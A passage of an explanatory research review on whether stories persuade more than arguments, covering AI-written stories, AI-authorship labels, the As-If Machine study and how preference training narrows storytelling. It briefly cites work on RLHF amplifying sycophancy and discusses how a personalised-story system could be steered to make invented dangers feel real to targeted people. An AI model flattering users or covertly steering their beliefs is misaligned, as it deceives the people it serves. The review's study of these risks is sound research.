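To test resistance, researchers would have to present a counterargument. They could give some people Ruth's story and others the stopping distances, then have everyone hear from the neighbour who waited for an ambulance. If stories protect beliefs better than arguments do, the neighbour should change fewer minds among the people who were given Ruth's story.

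It's also doubtful whether the longer messages were stories. In the example Musolff and colleagues print, the analyst praises the executives for their vision and discipline and concludes that the whole company benefits from such leadership. The paragraph has no individual character or particular event. By the definitions used here, it is closer to an argument because it supports a verdict with reasons.

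The praise may have caused the lasting effect. When the researchers replaced the evaluative paragraphs with more neutral ones, the gap between the two formats fell to 0.9 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. In the restaurant experiment, by contrast, people remembered even neutral stories much better than statistics. The qualities that make a message memorable may therefore differ from those that keep it persuasive after a correction. An argument full of praise or blame might have as much lasting effect as a story.

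### Stories inside arguments

Speakers can usually combine stories and arguments, and Kalla and Broockman studied the combination in conversations between canvassers and voters. In a field experiment published in 2020, canvassers who used only arguments had no detectable effect on voters' attitudes towards unauthorised immigrants. When canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters and listened without judging, the voters became less hostile. The change was small, at about 0.08 standard deviations, but lasted at least four months. Rahmani and colleagues cite Kalla and Broockman's 2023 work as evidence that stories told in conversation can encourage empathy with other groups.

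The comparison is valuable because it took place outside the laboratory and tested what stories add to arguments. But the canvassers also asked voters about their own experiences and listened to the answers, and being heard may have mattered as much to voters as anything the canvassers said. Chatbots may not be able to copy this. In the experiment with eight instructions, the chatbots told to use deep canvassing, a similar approach, were the least persuasive. That result concerns opinions immediately after the conversation, so it doesn't rule out a more lasting effect.

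Evidence from written debates is more plentiful but weaker. *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) draws on 963,253 comments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to dispute it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. The comments date from 2013 to 2015, long before chatbots could have written them. Seven students labelled 620 posts and comments, and the researchers used these labels to train models that scored the rest on how closely they resembled stories.

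Comments that were one standard deviation more story-like had 57% higher odds of earning a delta, after adjusting for their length and for who wrote the comment and the original post. About 1.1% of comments earn a delta, so an increase of this size would raise the chance to about 1.8%.

In one of the discussions, a poster called "be yourself" totally useless advice. A commenter replied that he used to act on dates like the person he thought the woman wanted. He understood the advice only after his parents, some friends and finally a date had given it to him, and it then helped him. The poster awarded a delta and mentioned the example. The story was also a sound argument, because one person whom the advice helped is enough to refute "totally useless". Ruth's accident can't settle a question about speed limits in the same way, because the answer depends on how often such accidents happen and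 on the drawbacks of slower traffic.

Nabhani and colleagues also examined which features of a story predicted success. Curiosity, which they define as leaving readers intrigued by missing details about past events, was by far the strongest. Each standard deviation of curiosity came with 82% higher odds of success. Suspense added 16%. The ordering of events added only 6% and clear characters 3%, although characters and events are the core of most definitions of a story. Surprise lowered the odds by 11%. Some of the advantage of stories may therefore come from making people want to know more, which an argument that begins with a puzzle can also do.

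None of this shows that the stories changed people's minds. Commenters choose when to tell a story, and those with relevant experience may also know more about the subject and argue better. The comparison group is every comment without a delta, which probably includes jokes, side remarks and requests for clarification that weren't meant to persuade the poster. These seldom contain stories, so including them would make storytelling look more effective than it is. Adjusting for length removes only part of this difference.

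Two earlier analyses of the same forum, one of them also led by Nabhani, found weaker links between stories and deltas. The new analysis may be more sensitive because it measures degrees of storytelling with a different model. Even so, it can't separate the effect of a story from the skill of the person telling it. An experiment could separate the two by removing the anecdote from a random half of comments that contain one, then showing all the comments to people who hold the opposing view.

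## What AI-written stories do to readers

People wrote nearly all the stories used in persuasion research. A language model can write a new story for every reader, though perhaps a less convincing one. In an early test, readers argued against ChatGPT's stories no more than against stories by people. In a more recent test, writing a story about their own lives with an AI's help considerably changed some people's policy views. Telling readers that an AI wrote a story usually lowers their opinion of it. Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial comparing AI-written stories with AI-written arguments, so it is unclear which are more persuasive.

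### ChatGPT's versions of published stories

In *Can AI tell good stories?*, Chu and Liu (2024) ran an early test. They took stories from other researchers' experiments and had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, write its own versions from the published descriptions. More than 2,000 people read one version or the other in three preregistered experiments. Chu and Liu also told some readers that a person had written ChatGPT's story, and others that ChatGPT had written the person's.

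In the first and third experiments, ChatGPT's versions absorbed readers about as much as the human ones and provoked less counterarguing. In the second, they absorbed readers less and provoked about as much counterarguing. These results fit poorly with the theory that absorption keeps people from objecting, because ChatGPT's version never absorbed readers more than the human one. Chu and Liu think ChatGPT's fluent, logical writing made the events more believable. A reader looking for false notes, as Green and Brock's students did, might find fewer in a text where every event follows neatly from the last.

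Despite raising fewer objections to ChatGPT's stories, readers generally found them only as persuasive as stories by people, according to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024).

GPT-4 is long out of date, and no replication with a newer model seems to have measured counterarguing. GPT-3.5, an even older model, wrote slightly less absorbing stories than students did. For *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) asked 100 German students to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words in 50 minutes, each about a different character, such as a creative saleswoman. GPT-3.5 wrote 100 stories from the same prompts. Then 380 people each read one of the 200 stories without hearing anything about AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students' stories scored 4.90 for transportation (absorption in the story) and GPT-3.5's scored 4.65, a difference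 of 0.21 standard deviations. Readers enjoyed both kinds equally and couldn't reliably tell whether a student or an AI had written theirs.

Appel and colleagues trace the gap to pronouns. Words such as "I", "you" and "she" made up 11.4% of the students' text and 8.9% of GPT-3.5's. First-person pronouns differed most, at 2.8% and 0.2%. Stories with more pronouns absorbed readers more, and in their statistical model pronoun use accounts for about 0.18 of the 0.25-point gap. Pronoun use may partly reflect something else, such as how much a story describes its characters' thoughts. If pronouns are the cause, users can easily fix the weakness by asking for a story in the first person.

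Many readers prefer newer models' prose to that of expert writers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) had 516 college-educated readers and 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing compare excerpts by AI models and expert writers. When the models worked only from a prompt, the readers with creative writing training preferred the human writing almost eight to one. The other readers leaned towards the AI, choosing its excerpts for writing quality in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. Most people a chatbot might try to persuade resemble these readers. However, the study did not ask readers whether an excerpt had changed their minds.

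### A story about the reader's own life

A novelist can't rewrite Ruth's story for every driver on Mill Lane, but an AI can. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built a system that helps people write about their own lives as if some policy risk had come true. It consists of four agents, each a language model (GPT-4.1-mini in the latest version) with its own task:

1. The Initializer reads a form that the participant has filled in about their circumstances and writes how the event begins for them. This opening appears at the top of the page.
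2. The Predictor forecasts how the event would affect this person.
3. The Storyteller combines the opening and the effects into a plot.
4. The Autocompleter follows the plot and offers a few words whenever the participant stops typing. Pressing Tab accepts them.

For the speed limit, the form might show that a driver collects her daughter from school at half past three. The story could then open with the driver running late and turning into Mill Lane at 30, and she would write what happens next.

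In the first experiment, 333 Americans spent about six minutes on a story in which they themselves had to wait 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut training grants. Another 331 read an expert-written vignette about a girl whose cancer was cured by immunotherapy. The remaining 343 used the first group's writing system for an unrelated story, about meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours. The second experiment had the same three groups but dealt with a cyberattack on satellites, and its vignette came from a NATO workshop.

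Ashkinaze and colleagues measured attitudes and "psychological closeness", which is how near a risk feels to one's own life. The table gives the As-If Machine's advantage over each control group in standard deviations.

| Outcome and control group | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite cybersecurity (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with the vignette | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
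| Attitudes, compared with the vignette | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The effect on closeness was almost the same in both experiments, but only the satellite story changed attitudes much. Ashkinaze and colleagues think people already had firmer views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. Among participants who knew little about science funding, the effects on attitudes were 0.32 and 0.21, while among the rest they were close to zero. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers also changed the questions. The first experiment used only two, about how much the participant had benefited from American science and what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health. The second used seven, covering spending priorities and willingness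 to vote against cuts.

The vignettes also seem to have persuaded people very little, based on a rough comparison of the two control groups made by subtracting one row of the table from another. People who read about the girl with cancer supported science funding about 0.06 standard deviations less than people who had written about celebrities or colours. The NATO vignette did better than unrelated writing by only about 0.13 standard deviations. Outperforming these two vignettes is therefore poor evidence that an AI's personalised story persuades better than a good story by a person. Comparing the AI stories with unrelated writing is more informative, and it shows a large effect for satellites.

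### Closeness and absorption

The As-If Machine follows principles from research on transportation, yet absorption seems to explain little of its advantage. Ashkinaze and colleagues pooled the comparisons with the vignettes and fitted a model in which the system makes a risk feel closer, closeness increases absorption, and both change attitudes. Multiplying the estimates along each route gives its contribution:

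- through closeness alone: 0.37 × 0.42 ≈ 0.16
- through closeness and then absorption: 0.37 × 0.61 × 0.21 ≈ 0.05
- through absorption alone: 0.01 × 0.21 ≈ 0.00

Together, the three routes account for 59% of the effect on attitudes. The last route is close to zero because, apart from what closeness explains, the system made people no more absorbed than the vignettes did. A vignette can also be absorbing, but it is about somebody else. Participants' comments fit this account. In the first experiment, they most often praised the story for connecting a remote issue to their lives.

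These figures don't prove that closeness changes attitudes. The researchers randomly assigned people to the writing system, not to a level of closeness, and asked about closeness, absorption and attitudes in the same session. People may have said satellites felt relevant to them because they had come to care about satellites. Some of the questions also overlap, since one measure of closeness was whether science funding felt relevant to the participant's life and one measure of attitudes was how much science had benefited them personally. The researchers also modeled closeness as coming before absorption, and a different order would change how much of the effect is attributed to each.

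The control groups give another reason for doubt. By the same subtraction as before, the vignettes made the two risks feel 0.44 and 0.52 standard deviations closer than unrelated writing did. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that each standard deviation of closeness was associated with a difference of 0.41 in attitudes to science funding and 0.62 in attitudes to satellite security. If closeness were the cause, the vignettes should have raised support by about 0.18 and 0.32, but the actual differences were about −0.06 and 0.13. Closeness may still matter, but something else about writing one's own story seems to contribute.

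One possible explanation for the stories' effect is that they give readers new information. About a third of the positive comments on the satellite story were about discovering how much of everyday life depends on satellites, including card and phone payments. One participant wrote that "a lot of what I use works on these systems". A short list of services that would fail without satellites might teach this just as well. Another possible explanation is that people persuade themselves when they have to work out the consequences of an event in their own words.

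### Steering a story that someone else writes

Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that a system like theirs could make an invented danger feel personal to a targeted audience. They consider it less risky than AI content that people only read, because participants write the story themselves and can reject any suggestion. They also told participants the general scenario beforehand. But they add that someone else running the system could omit that disclosure, and would control the scenario and how hard the agents steer.

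The study's own results suggest that the freedom to reject suggestions is a weak safeguard. Participants accepted only 4,068 of 23,496 suggestions, or about 17%, and those who accepted more of the AI's text were no more affected than those who accepted less. The AI's main influence may come earlier, when it writes the opening. By the time participants start typing, budget cuts have already caused a 14-month wait in the story.

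Implausibility was the most common complaint about the satellite story, which one participant called "too doomsday to be believable." Others doubted the 14-month wait, or accepted it but didn't believe that funding cuts had caused it. Precise details help people imagine an event, but also give them something to dispute. Complaints about plausibility were more common in the satellite experiment, yet attitudes changed more there, so these objections didn't prevent a large average effect.

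The stories could also distract from the policy. In the first experiment, about 13% of the critical comments came from people who had focused on their own predicament and thought less about science funding in general. A driver who writes about nearly hitting a child might decide to be more careful without forming a view on the speed limit.

### What an AI label does to a story

Participants in those experiments knew they were writing with an AI, and those who disliked AI were affected about as much as those who liked it. AI involvement seems to matter more to readers of finished stories. In Chu and Liu's experiments, labeling a story as AI-written reduced transportation (absorption in the story), increased counterarguing and weakened the beliefs the story implied, whether a person or an AI had written it.

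Messingschlager and Appel found this effect before ChatGPT was released. In *Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation* (2022), they gave people short stories by human authors and told half of the readers that an AI had written them. Among 325 German readers of two stories about couples, the AI label lowered transportation from 4.91 to 4.35 on a 1-to-7 scale (0.45 standard deviations). A second experiment with 489 Americans found the same reduction for stories about everyday life. For science fiction the reduction was only 0.17 and not statistically significant, perhaps because readers think an AI is better qualified to write in that genre. Readers' attitudes to AI again made no detectable difference.

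Messingschlager and Appel didn't measure whether the stories changed anyone's beliefs. Van Laer and colleagues reported a pooled correlation of 0.44 between transportation and attitudes. If that correlation were entirely causal, a loss of 0.45 standard deviations in transportation would reduce a story's effect on attitudes by about 0.2 standard deviations, which is a rough upper limit. Many stories have effects no larger than that, so an AI label could cancel much of a story's effect.

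More recent research has mostly measured how good people think a text is. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, ran 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants and consistently found lower ratings for creative writing when readers believed an AI had written it or helped. According to Michigan Ross, Berg's business school, the average drop was 6.2%. Readers mainly seemed to find such writing less authentic. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports that both people and AI models that judge stories have a similar bias in favour of text attributed to a person.

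In *Know Your Author* (2026), labels made no reliable difference to how about 250 readers rated short fiction, but that result doesn't rule out a small penalty. Stories with a human label had an average rating of 4.72, compared with 4.52 for those with an AI label. The gap is about 4%, not far from 6.2%, and the sample is too small to distinguish a penalty of that size from chance. Oddly, stories without any label got the lowest ratings (4.37), although that difference may also be chance.

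Many people read fiction that they know an AI wrote. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta and Antoniak, 2026) examined over 500,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT and found that more than a third involved generating fiction, including role-play and fan fiction. A small number of heavy users accounted for much of it. An AI label gives these readers no new information, and because they chose to read AI fiction, they may mind AI authorship less than the average participant in an experiment.

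### Labels on arguments

An AI label may weaken an argument less than it weakens a story. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-known policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model wrote the message, another that a policy expert did, and a third nothing about the author. On average, the messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points out of 100.

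The messages' effect was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be chance (95% interval −2.89 to +0.80). It was 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so the result doesn't come from people ignoring the label. Among participants who believed what they were told about the author, the gap between the AI and human labels was 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. These intervals are consistent with a modest penalty of up to a third of the messages' effect, but a penalty that removed most of the effect is very unlikely.

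The label also described the AI as an expert, which may have offset some distrust. Other researchers have found that the supposed author does matter for arguments. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026), a review, describes Ji and Zhang's finding that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly made up for this. It also cites an experiment with 554 people in which a chatbot reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when participants thought they were talking to a person.

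### Whether fiction needs a human author

AI labels might weaken stories and leave arguments alone. In a 2025 preprint, Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to reduce persuasion more if AI messages become more personal. They reason that factual, logical messages are credible whoever wrote them, while human writers rely more on vivid imagery and personal stories. A car's stopping distance at 20 miles an hour is the same whether a person or a machine reports it, but Ruth's story has no such independent support.

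But the two sets of experiments mostly measured different outcomes. Chu and Liu asked about beliefs, while the other studies of labelled stories asked about absorption or quality. Gallegos and colleagues measured changes in policy views, and they point out that people's opinion of a political message often doesn't predict how much it persuades them. The contrast can disappear when researchers measure the same outcome for both forms. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), readers gave lower quality ratings to both argumentative essays and creative stories when they learned that an AI had helped write them.

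Only one of these experiments varied both the form of a message and its apparent source while measuring persuasion. *AI vs. Human Voices* (Dai, Lee and Kim, 2023) tested 228 people with a spoken message correcting myths about COVID-19 vaccines. The message either told a story or didn't, and either a human or an AI voice read it. The human voice was more persuasive overall, and its advantage was greater for the story. That supports the idea that stories depend more on a human source. But the experiment was small, with an average of 57 people per combination, and the AI only spoke the words. The story may have been less persuasive in the AI voice because the voice sounded flat, regardless of who listeners thought had written it.

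It is also unclear what a story loses when readers learn that an AI wrote it. Messingschlager and Appel suggest that readers expect an author to have felt something like what the characters feel. A novelist who invents Ruth may have braked too late herself, or at least knows what fear is like. The smaller penalty for science fiction fits this explanation, because no human author has lived among sentient robots either. The loss can't simply be the belief that the events happened, because Green and Brock's readers were no less absorbed when a story was labeled as fiction.

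An AI label would probably weaken a chatbot's story more if the story were presented as true. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), labeling AI-generated images reduced belief in their implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph persuades partly because it is evidence that something happened, and the label removes that evidence. A chatbot's eyewitness account of an accident on Mill Lane would lose its value in the same way.

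Stories probably depend more than arguments on readers believing that the author is human, but the evidence is one small experiment and comparisons between quite different studies. The As-If Machine suggests a way around this dependence, which is to have readers with relevant experience help write the story. Participants wrote most of the text and supplied most of the feelings, while the AI supplied settings, such as streets and kitchens, and the course of events. In early trials, users had objected when the AI finished "I was..." with an emotion they didn't have, so Ashkinaze and colleagues told it not to describe what people thought or felt.

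### Explanations in paragraphs

Research on AI "narratives" sometimes concerns texts that aren't stories. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) use "narrative" for explanations in ordinary prose. Their 320 participants judged from a table of facts whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. All of them saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and some also saw its explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

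People followed the AI's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. The persuasive explanation had a similar effect that fell just short of statistical significance, and the extreme one had a smaller effect. None of the explanations made people's decisions more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, people given an explanation followed both right and wrong predictions more often, so the added errors offset the gains.

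This is a reason to be wary of fluent prose in general. A model can write a convincing paragraph for a wrong prediction as easily as for a right one, even without a character or a plot. The neutral style also did at least as well as the persuasive ones, so the extra reliance can't have come from rhetoric alone. Marusich and colleagues didn't test an actual story, such as an account of a similar student who failed, or an explanation in bullet points, so their results can't show whether stories would mislead people more than other explanations, or paragraphs more than lists.

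### Stories against arguments

The evidence closest to a direct comparison favours stories, but each piece has a serious gap. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), about 200 people read AI-written accounts of a civic issue. Readers of accounts based mainly on people's experiences reported more trust in people with different views than readers of accounts based mainly on opinions (3.64 versus 3.26). They also reported more respect. But both texts were stories of a kind, and trusting people who hold another view is different from adopting it. Some readers were upset to learn that an AI had written the accounts.

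In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people debated with a language model and afterwards rated its replies. Among participants who changed their position, 50% of the replies that used a personal story counted as persuasive, compared with 34% of those that appealed to logic. The model took these stories from what users had told it. A chatbot that uses a user's own experience doesn't have to invent one, and neither does the As-If Machine. But the model used stories when users had shared them, not at random, so those users may have been easier to persuade anyway. A reply that users found persuasive also may not be what changed their minds.

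In conversation trials that randomly assigned a storytelling instruction, the models kept giving facts. The As-If Machine did produce stories but didn't compare them with arguments. It changed attitudes to satellite security by 0.67 standard deviations, which is a large effect for a few minutes' work, but people who know little about an issue are often easy to persuade with facts too. GPT-4.1-mini could have used the same form to write each participant a personal list of the payments, journeys and calls that a satellite attack would disrupt. If that list had changed attitudes by 0.6 standard deviations, the story would have added almost nothing. A change of only 0.2 would have made the As-If Machine the best evidence yet that an AI can persuade people more with a story than with an argument.

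## Whether preference training removes storytelling or only makes it rarer

Preference-trained models still write stories when asked. Their stories resemble one another more than people's stories do, and training also seems to reduce the conflict and surprise in them. Training may make stories rarer in other responses, such as advice, but nobody seems to have counted them before and after training. In theory, the drop could range from slight to almost total, depending on how far developers let the model move from its starting point.

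### From a score to a share of answers

Most papers use β instead of λ for the constant in the penalty for drifting from the starting model. They measure drift as KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities. The probabilities that earn the highest total reward then follow a simple formula, which *EXACT* (2026) derives in full:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

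The sign ∝ means "proportional to", since the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. To see where the formula comes from, imagine moving a little probability from answer B to answer A. This gains r_A − r_B in reward but increases the penalty. At the best point the gain and the cost are equal, which gives:

new odds of A against B = old odds × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

Suppose stories had the same win rate as paragraphs have against lists, about 26%. The difference in scores would then be ln(0.26 / 0.74), or about −1.05. Suppose also that 20% of the starting model's answers to requests for advice contain a story, which is odds of 0.25.

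| β | Odds of a story multiplied by | Share of answers with a story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.00003 | 0.0007%, or about 1 in 140,000 |

The same opinion among raters can therefore have a mild or extreme effect. Even the last row isn't zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every answer some probability if the starting model did. But actual training can miss the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small and answers are scored only as right or wrong, a model tends to settle on very few acceptable answers, because repeating one is easy to learn.

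The starting share of 20% is made up, and the real share depends on the model's training data. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) found that narrative was unevenly spread across the sources of a large open collection of training text. The example answers that models learn from before preference training may also contain few stories.

The score difference assumes that stories and other answers are equally good in every other way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies the same formula to models that tell users what they want to hear. In its analysis, a trait becomes more common if the model's answers with that trait receive higher rewards, after exponentiation, than its answers without it. If a model told stories mainly where they answered the question well, stories could become more common even with raters who generally preferred lists.

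### A penalty that depends on the request

The illustration's most important assumption is that the penalty applies whatever the user asks. Movva and colleagues' dataset study can't easily show whether it does. If the starting model tells a story 95% of the time when a user asks for one, a general penalty of −1.05 would lower that to 87% at β = 1 and to about 0.05% at β = 0.1.

That second figure is far from what models do in practice. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four models five short requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small version of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Of the 20,000 results, 19,864 had a named character. Reward models may have learned when users want stories, or the reward for following instructions may outweigh a general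 bias against stories. Developers may also have kept β high enough for that bias to have little effect.

Studies of style don't show that models generally avoid narrative either. For *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), Milička, Marklová and Cvrček gave models the first 500 words of British texts from many genres and compared their continuations with the originals. One measure was a standard linguistic scale of narrative style, on which past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns raise a text's score. The continuations differed little from the originals on this scale but strongly on some others. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that all but one of its models wrote more narrative academic prose than people did. In creative writing, some models were less narrative than people and others were equally or more so. A penalty on narrative in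 every kind of text should have pushed all these results in the same direction.

### Default behaviour and capability

Milička and colleagues also had to distinguish what a model does by default from what it can do. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, continued the 500-word passage without being told to. Models trained to follow instructions tended to treat the passage as a task, answering questions in it, summarising it or rating it. The researchers solved this by adding a short instruction to continue in the same style. Without it, they might have concluded that instruction-trained models couldn't continue a story.

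An instruction changes the old probability in the formula. The penalty that cuts stories from 20% to 8% of answers to requests for advice cuts them only from 95% to 87% when the user asks for a story. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), models told to make arguments more emotional through storytelling did so, although the results were somewhat less coherent than with loaded words or vivid language.

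The best evidence that models avoid anecdotes by default comes from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 100 Americans to write essays about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini. Essays written mostly by the AI contained half as many pronouns as those written without it, and relied more on statistics and expert opinion and less on personal experience. But participants chose how much to use the AI, so heavy users may have had less to say about their own lives.

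Abdulhai and colleagues also had three newer models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The models often deleted anecdotes, and even when told to make minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. But they used more emotional language, both positive and negative. So a model can tend to leave out personal stories without tending to avoid emotion.

Both comparisons are between models and people, so they can't show that preference training caused the difference. To isolate the effect of training, researchers could put the same advice questions to OLMo at each stage of its training and count the answers that contain a story. OLMo's developers have published the versions needed for this.

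Further training could bring stories back without anyone asking for them. If a reward model scored replies by how far they changed people's minds, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, it would score stories higher wherever they persuaded best. At β = 1, a score advantage of 1.05 would raise their share from 8% back to 20%. Recovery from a share of 1 in 140,000 would be much harder, because a system that picked the best of 12 candidate replies would have a story among them only about once in 12,000 turns, unless developers asked for stories or supplied examples.

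### What each stage does to a story

Researchers have already compared OLMo's stages on how it writes stories, if not on how often. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, gave four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo the opening of a published story and compared the continuations with the human author's. Most of the openings came from 3,023 stories in *The New Yorker*. The four versions were:

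- the base model
- the model after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns from example answers
- the model after direct preference optimization, which adjusts it directly on pairs of better and worse answers
- the final model, after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results

The table compares the base and final versions with the authors of the *New Yorker* stories.

| Measure | Human authors | Base model | Final model |
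|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic shifts within a story | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.52 |
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |

Preference training accounts for only part of these changes. Variation between stories fell from 6.03 to 0.84 after supervised fine-tuning, then to 0.49 after the preference stage. The first drop may partly reflect a change in the prompt, from a bare opening to an instruction. But when the model continued the same opening five times, it kept 83% of the base model's variation in style after supervised fine-tuning and only 37% to 43% after the later stages. Preference training seems to have caused most of the narrowing in that test.

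D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found a similar pattern in a smaller OLMo. They collected stories by people and ten models for 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, then used an automated method to judge which of two stories was closer to a third. When people had written both the third story and one of the two candidates, the human candidate was judged closer only 30.8% of the time. For most models, the equivalent figure was between 80% and 90%. OLMo after supervised fine-tuning had the lowest figure of any model, 62.6%, so its stories became more alike in the later stages of training.

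Raters may cause some of this narrowing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who compare answers systematically favour familiar text. Hamilton and Mimno's results are consistent with that. Of their 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "lighthouse" and the name "Elias". The words appeared in 3.0% of the stories in OLMo's fine-tuning data, 8.0% in its preference data and 10.9% in its reinforcement learning data. But Hamilton and Mimno looked only at the preferred story in each pair, so they can't tell whether these words were the reason it was preferred.

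The narrowing also occurs outside storytelling. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) asked two versions of a Qwen model 200 factual questions, ten times each. The base version gave an average of 9.26 distinct answers per question, and the trained version gave 3.58.

### Whether the stories are worth recovering

Some researchers think training has made models worse storytellers. If they're right, getting models to tell stories again would add little persuasive power. Li and colleagues cite West and Potts's finding that base models do better than their trained versions at tasks that need unpredictable writing. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that cut off about a third of its short stories before the end. That model also left out the punchlines of its jokes, so it seems to have had trouble finishing answers in general. Fine-tuning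 also doesn't always involve preference training.

Base models are a poor standard for quality. D K and Hatzel left OLMo's base version out of their comparison because it didn't write coherent stories or keep to the word limit. Some of the variety that training removes is incoherence, and training made OLMo able to write a usable short story on request.

Li and colleagues say that the final model ends up emotionally further from human authors than the base model was, but their figures don't show this in percentage points. The base model's share of conflict was 27 points above the human share, while the final model's was about 12 points below it. For surprise and curiosity the gap shrank from 12 points to 8, and for neutral sentences it stayed at 16. In three other model families, training lowered the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity from 55–68% to 33–39%, closer to the human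 share of 41%.

The final OLMo may still have lost something that helps stories persuade. Curiosity best predicted success in Nabhani and colleagues' study of Reddit debates, although they measured it differently. Li and colleagues didn't ask readers about the continuations and make no claim about their quality.

Similarity between stories matters less to someone who reads only one. A driver who gets a single story about Elias braking too late on Mill Lane won't know that thousands of other users have read about Elias too. The similarity could matter to someone who talks to chatbots every day, because Graeber and colleagues found that stories fade from memory faster when their details resemble those of other stories.

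Users can recover some of the variety, depending on the method. D K and Hatzel showed models all the earlier stories and asked for one as different as possible, but this helped little. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, made OLMo's stories more varied after supervised fine-tuning but hardly changed them after preference training. Zhang and colleagues report more success with a prompt that asks the model for several answers and their probabilities. Retraining is another option. D K and Hatzel cite work by Chakrabarty and Dhillon in which models fine-tuned on high-quality books reached an expert level of writing.

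### Developers' written rules

Developers' written rules, as well as raters' preferences, shape how models try to influence people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how models should behave. One default in the first version, from 2024, was "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. His later post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a rule in the February 2025 version against helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. OpenAI said of that version that models should answer politically sensitive questions thoughtfully, "without promoting any particular agenda".

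These rules apply to arguments as much as to stories. A model that tried not to change anyone's mind wouldn't volunteer Ruth's accident or the stopping distances to a driver who hadn't asked. The rules could therefore make unrequested persuasion rarer without changing the proportion of stories to arguments.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models focuses more on how Claude influences people. It allows appeals to emotion or self-interest only when they are accurate and relevant, and it rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. Ruth's story could meet that standard if Claude made clear that it was invented and if the danger it describes is real. The constitution's honesty rules apply to Claude's sincere assertions, so Claude would break them by claiming to remember an accident, but not by writing a persuasive story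 at a user's request.

A rule against invented experience would therefore affect some stories much more than arguments, and it would add to any penalty from raters. If a developer's grading system took another 2 points off any answer with a made-up memory, the share of such answers would fall from 8% to about 1% at β = 1. Researchers could distinguish the rule's effect from that of raters' preferences by counting first-person and third-person anecdotes separately, because the rule should suppress only first-person ones. But published rules can't explain all of the avoidance of "I", since GPT-3.5 came out before the first Model Spec and hardly used first-person pronouns even in the fiction that Appel and colleagues studied.

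## Whether story-based persuasion needs its own tests

Google DeepMind's published studies of manipulation have no storytelling condition, and OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025. The lack of story-specific tests is a gap only if tests that let a model use any method would miss the persuasive effects of stories. Existing results don't show whether they would, but one trial with a few thousand participants probably could.

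### Google's threshold and the studies behind it

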